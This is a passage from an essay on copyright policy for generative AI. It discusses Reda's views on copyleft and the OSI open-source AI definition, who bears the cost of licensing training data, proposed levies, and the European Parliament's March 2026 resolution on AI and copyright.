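Reda's article is about code and does not discuss artistic style, but his premises apply to it too. Copyright leaves styles free because they are ways of working that other artists can learn and develop. If it protected them, the first synth-pop band could have demanded a licence from every later one. GEMA prompted Suno's software to produce "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but it sued over particular songs, not the genre. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges counted an author's choice of words and range of expression as information that a model may extract.

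Suppose a company generates a picture in an illustrator's style that reproduces nothing recognisable from the illustrator's pictures. If Reda is right, the picture infringes no copyright, and if no human contributed creatively to it, nobody owns it. The illustrator then cannot stop the company from imitating the style, nor can the company stop competitors from copying the picture. Clients who want exclusive rights therefore have some reason to keep hiring people, though many may not care about exclusivity.

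A model may have taken more than a style even if its output contains no long copied passages. The software developer eevee, a prominent critic of Copilot, commented under Reda's article that someone who interleaved the sentences of two novels would obviously produce something derived from both, even if no long passage matched either. The Munich court's test of recognisable creative elements can deal with such a mixture better than counting matching words.

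### Whether copyleft developers would gain from wider copyright

Reda's article mainly addresses free-software developers. He argues that they would not need copyleft licences if copyright gave owners less control. He thinks it absurd for copyleft supporters to demand an extension of copyright, because any extension would also strengthen restrictive licences, which are far more common.

eevee, a critic of GitHub's Copilot, denied wanting more copyright and objected that GitHub had built a proprietary product from code whose authors wanted to keep it out of such products. Linux Magazine's *The Latest Challenge to Copyleft* warned that Copilot could become a way to sneak copyleft code into proprietary programs. Existing law covers the clearest cases, because a recognisable copy of a substantial GPL program is still a copy whatever tool produced it.

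Copyright does not prevent an AI system from writing a new program that does the same job in different code. Writing in Techdirt, Weinberg considered this possible but thought it would take a very different Copilot. AI systems can now write whole programs, so the concern is more serious than it was in 2021. Using copyright to stop this would give developers control over what a program does. Such control would have endangered free software, which began with the GNU project's effort to rewrite the Unix operating system.

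A reader raised a better objection to Reda, that copyleft also limits trade secrecy. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code, and related licences extend this duty to online services. Without copyright, the reader argued, many more companies would keep their code secret and share it only under confidentiality agreements. Reda partly anticipates this, noting that licences could still require publication by contract. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, whereas copyright also binds a company that gets the code from someone else.

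This is a good reason to keep copyright in software, but a weaker one to extend it to AI. Wider rights would force an AI company to open its products only if it needed copyleft code. According to TechnoLlama, only about 20% of open-source projects used the GPL's two main versions in 2017, and most used more permissive licences. A company could leave the GPL projects out of its training data and keep its model secret.

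## Who would gain if AI training had to be licensed

### Reda and the Open Source AI Definition

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting an equivalent definition for AI. Some participants wanted a model to count as open only if its developer published the complete training dataset. Reda argued against this in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. OSI introduced him as GitHub's director of developer policy and said he took part out of personal interest in copyright reform.

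His argument starts from a difference between code and data. People who publish open-source software normally hold the rights in it, so they can release the source code and license it to everyone, but the developer of an AI model usually does not own the training data. The text and data mining (TDM) exception covers copying other people's works but not making them available. If open models had to come with their datasets, their developers could not use the exception to train on other people's works, while companies that publish nothing could use it fully. In that case, Reda wrote, the exceptions "would only support proprietary AI models".

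He gives the example of a text on a public website that keeps every earlier version. The owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of mining, so training on the text is legal in the EU but republishing it is not. A developer who trains a model on it can still publish which version they used, when and where they retrieved it, and how software split it into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. Another developer can then fetch the same text and build an equivalent dataset without either of them infringing copyright.

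The example works well because the old version stays online, whereas most web pages change or disappear without a record. The owner may also opt out after the first model is finished, which would bar a second commercial developer from copying a text that the first one used lawfully. The published instructions would still be accurate, but only a research organisation could lawfully follow them.

Reda supports public domain datasets but doubts that training only on public domain material solves the problem in general, because the public domain differs from country to country. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty between the two countries. Texts by US government employees are in the public domain only in the US. These differences matter more for publishing a dataset than for training on it. Copying has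 to be legal only where it takes place, whereas a dataset on the internet has to be legal in every country where people can download it.

The French company Pleias has nevertheless built models entirely on openly licensed texts. It regards such data as legally safe under any copyright regime, according to Drabczyk and Tarkowski's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026). If Reda is right about Mickey Mouse, Pleias is too confident. But Pleias shows that a developer can publish a model together with its data, if users accept a less capable model than proprietary ones.

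### Whether a model can be open without its data

Many free-software developers rejected the compromise. Paul Barker (2024) argues that nobody can effectively study or modify an AI system without its complete training data, and reports that most people in a discussion at the OggCamp conference agreed, though one participant compared the data to a programmer's private notes, which open-source projects don't have to publish either. A contributor to OSI's forum, in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, explained that a comparison with ordinary software fails because a model's behaviour comes from its data, whereas anyone can check how the free text editor Emacs behaves on Apple's closed operating system.

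The Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted the final definition, version 1.0, in October 2024, and it largely follows the approach Reda defended. Developers must release the model's code and parameters and describe all the training data, including data they cannot share. They must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. They do not have to publish the dataset itself. Bradley Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected within days that OSI had weakened the term it was supposed to protect.

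Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives a practical reason for the choice: data matters for studying a model, but people who modify one do not necessarily need it. Much current work on modifying models does not require the original data. The Slovenian project GAMS, for instance, took a model that others had trained mostly on English and continued training it on Slovene. But a researcher who suspects that a model learned a prejudice from particular websites will want to read those websites, and a description of "unshareable" data will not help much.

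Reda wrote that requiring publication of training data would have "little added benefit", which underestimates what other developers lose without it. The HPLT project spent six million euros on cleaning web data and produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that it is legally uncertain whether anyone may share the result, so other researchers have to repeat the work. A stricter definition of open-source AI would not have removed that uncertainty. Drabczyk and Tarkowski instead propose a legal right to share data for scientific research. Reda takes the ban on republishing as given, so his argument is no reason to oppose such a right.

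### Whether licensing would protect the largest companies

Some critics argue that compulsory licensing would entrench the companies that already dominate AI. Reda does not appear to have made the argument in this form. When he named large technology corporations as the winners in 2021, he was writing about copyright in machine output. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) argues more generally that copyright's limits help prevent monopoly in AI and that weakening them would probably strengthen Big Tech. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) adds that a duty to license training data could make useful research prohibitively complicated and expensive. Reda's premise that wider copyright mostly strengthens restrictive licences supports a similar conclusion, but applying it to the market for training data is an inference.

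The argument assumes that licences are costly, that large companies can afford them, and that small developers and researchers cannot.

The best evidence of how much time and money licensing takes comes from eight interviews that Drabczyk and Tarkowski conducted, mostly with public AI projects in Europe. The two interviewers work for organisations that campaign for open access and wanted evidence to defend the research exception, but the details they report are specific. PLLUM, a group of Polish research institutions, needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and the texts it obtained made up only a small share of its data. GAMS negotiated for two years before Slovenia's national library agreed to open its digitised collection. OpenEuroLLM, which is building models for Europe's official languages, has no budget for licences.

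Not every rights holder required payment. Some Slovenian publishers supplied texts because taking part was good for their image, and the Slovenian Press Agency accepted technical support in return. A public project in a small language may get terms that publishers would refuse an American company. But most of these projects also need text on the scale of a web crawl, which goodwill does not provide.

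Large companies can clearly pay. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors. The settlement concerned pirated copies of books that the company had acquired, so the sum is not a market price for permission to train, but it shows how much a leading developer can pay and stay in business. The sum is about 200 times the cost of cleaning HPLT's web data.

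The Dutch model GPT-NL is the best counterexample to the claim that small developers cannot license training data. The research organisation TNO trained it on public domain, openly licensed and specially licensed texts. A group of Dutch data providers agreed to common terms, and each receives a share of revenue based on how much it contributed and how much TNO used. Sharing revenue requires less upfront capital than buying licences outright.

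But GPT-NL is not an open-source model. Companies must pay to use it, partly to finance further development and partly because the team believes that Dutch competition law forbids giving it away. A developer who gives a model away has no revenue to share with publishers, so a small company may be able to afford compulsory licensing when an open-source project cannot. The argument is therefore more convincing as a defence of open development than of small firms in general.

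The present rules also cost money because opt-outs take many forms. One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees said that filtering out reservations written in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the whole project's computing budget. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, sees a clear trend towards individual licensing deals and says the EU's mining rules encourage it by letting rightsholders opt out. The exception Reda defends may therefore lead to much the same market, in which the richest developers buy the best material and everyone else uses what remains.

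Free training does not necessarily weaken the large companies either, since they still have far more computing power. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* argues that training on publicly accessible content transfers both value and market power in a way that existing copyright was not designed to handle. Open Future does not favour compulsory licensing, and it doubts that market-based licences would scale or pay most contributors a meaningful amount.

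### The research exception as a safeguard

The research exception in Article 3 protects less in practice than it seems to, although supporters of licensing can argue that it would still protect researchers. Of the five projects in the study that copy protected web material under the TDM exception, only GAMS appears to make full use of Article 3. OpenEuroLLM and a repository of climate publications consider themselves covered by it but respect opt-outs anyway, while PLLUM and the German consortium SOOFI rely on Article 4.

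This is partly because these projects are cautious about their reputation, and partly because they want businesses to be able to use their models. Several of them doubt that research for that purpose still qualifies for a research exception. OSI's definition requires an open-source model to be free to use "for any purpose", so an exception that excluded later commercial use would exclude every model that meets the definition, even if a university trained it.

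Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, interprets current German law more generously. She writes that research projects that make their datasets freely available may use works without consent or payment, though the projects' own lawyers have evidently been less confident of this. Companies that sell datasets, she writes, must license works whose owners have opted out. On her reading, the law already rewards openness, and a reform could strengthen that reward.

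### What authors' groups demand

Initiative Urheberrecht, the coalition that commissioned the Dornis and Stober study, makes the opposite argument about large companies. Its *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a February statement to the German parliament's culture committee, describes the current system as a gift of European intellectual property to foreign technology companies. The coalition believes licensing would give European developers legal certainty and make the EU less dependent on those companies.

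Its central demand is an opt-in rule, under which nobody may train on a protected work without prior consent or a licence. The coalition says that opt-outs have failed in practice. Besides Dornis's point that authors cannot mark every copy, it objects that crawlers may ignore opt-out notices, that authors cannot inspect the logs that would prove this, and that opting out later does not remove a work from a finished model. The coalition argues that if nearly all rightsholders would opt out given a working method, the law should make refusal the default.

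Freelens, an association of photographers, likewise says that many creative people cannot enforce machine-readable reservations. At an event described in Open Future's *Sustaining original content in the age of generative AI* (2025), Tiemo Wölken, a Member of the European Parliament, said that only large rightsholders with bigger legal departments can currently defend their interests. Collective opt-outs can help some authors. VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, notes that GEMA has opted out for its entire music repertoire. A composer who belongs to GEMA therefore doesn't have to reserve each song, but a photographer or blogger without such an organisation has to make their own reservations.

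These are serious objections to the opt-out, and Reda's defence of the exception does not answer them. But opt-in also has a problem, because some people never respond. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 will probably neither opt out nor answer a request for a licence. Developers may use the post under the present rule but could not under opt-in, and the writer earns nothing either way. Opt-in could bring real income to publishers and professional artists, who do respond.

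The coalition also wants a rebuttable presumption of use, following a proposal in the French Senate. If there is some indication that a company used a work, such as output that closely resembles it, the company would have to prove otherwise. Authors would then not have to prove what happened inside a company whose records they cannot see. The presumption might even favour open developers, who already document their data under OSI's definition and could answer such a claim more easily than a secretive competitor. But any potential claimant could also use a detailed list of sources to decide whom to sue.

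For AI output, the coalition supports a new exclusive right, with an exception that would let developers use works in the output without permission but require them to pay. The coalition credits the detailed proposal to Robert Staats, whose paper VG Wort published. It also demands payment for past training and wants to limit the research exception to research with no later commercial use. This limit would harm open-source models most.

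### Senftleben's levy

In *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* (2025), Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposes letting developers copy works for training without permission, even if rightsholders have opted out. Companies that offer generative AI services would pay a levy, which collecting societies would pass on to authors.

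Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, wants AI providers to pay a levy that authors would receive whether or not anyone used their works, according to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. According to VG Wort, the legal scholar Hofmann would abolish the opt-out without requiring any payment, which goes further than the exception Reda defends.

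A levy avoids much of the objection about large companies, because nobody has to negotiate with thousands of publishers and no publisher can sell one developer exclusive access. The effect on small developers depends on how the law calculates the levy. If it is 2% of revenue from AI services, a company with ten billion euros of that revenue pays 200 million, and a university that gives its model away pays nothing. A business that sells access to someone else's open model would pay, but the model's developer would not. If the levy is a flat million euros per model, the large company will hardly notice it, but the university will probably stop releasing models.

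ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the head of Mistral, a French developer that competes with much larger American companies, has also called for a levy. This suggests that at least one challenger does not believe every payment to authors would benefit the incumbents.

Reda does not appear to have taken a public position on AI levies or on the role of collecting societies in them, so what follows is inferred from his writing on other questions. A levy is compatible with his stated views, because he objects to exclusive control over reading and processing information, and a levy gives nobody such control. But his views do not support treating the levy as a price for training, because he considers training lawful without permission. Drexl's version would fit his views better, since authors receive the money whether or not a company used their works.

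Even a well-designed levy would leave people on both sides dissatisfied. Initiative Urheberrecht insists that payment cannot replace consent, and an illustrator who does not want to help train an image generator would lose the right to refuse. Collecting societies can pay their members, but they have no obvious way to pay the programmers whose code trained Copilot, many of whom wanted attribution or copyleft rather than money. A levy also would not allow anyone to publish a dataset, so the difficulty Reda raised with OSI would remain.

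Users would probably bear most of the cost, since an economic study published by the European Parliament (2025) found that royalties largely fall on them rather than on AI firms. The study still favoured a statutory licence, which lets developers use works at a rate set by a public authority. According to the study, relying on licensing markets alone risks high clearance costs (the expense of finding rightsholders and agreeing terms with them) and too little training data.

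### The European Parliament's vote of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament took a different course by adopting *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution. Axel Voss steered it through Parliament, as he had the 2019 directive. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's legislative record.

In its resolution, Parliament calls current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and asks the European Commission for an additional legal framework. It favours voluntary collective licences for each sector and says that rightsholders must remain free to refuse. It opposes a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment, which makes a levy like Senftleben's politically difficult. It also wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage a list of opt-outs, and EU copyright law to apply to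 every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

Parliament supports the presumption of use, but only against providers that fail to meet its transparency rules. Those rules would be demanding, because the resolution's preamble calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, which is much more than OSI's definition requires. A small developer whose model was trained on billions of web pages might find it harder to produce that list than to pay a licence fee.

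Parliament asks the Commission to ensure that there are no restrictions on scientific, educational and non-commercial activities, or on commercial use of the results, "provided that adequate authorisations have been obtained from rights holders". Under that condition, a university that releases a model for any use might still need licences. Parliament agrees with Reda on machine output, insisting that content fully generated by AI should remain ineligible for copyright if it does not meet the usual criteria.

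In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission welcomes the resolution but promises little of what Parliament requested. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, including the TDM exceptions, and will explore measures to make licensing and enforcement easier. It is also finishing a study on an opt-out register that would identify works by their content, which could help authors whose works circulate on websites they don't control. It does not commit to an opt-in rule or a levy, and on the presumption of use it says only that it will explore ways to help rightsholders obtain information. MLex's *EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul as creators, tech groups clash* reports that the Commission has also asked for feedback on whether existing rules are sufficient, as a step towards "targeted" legislation.
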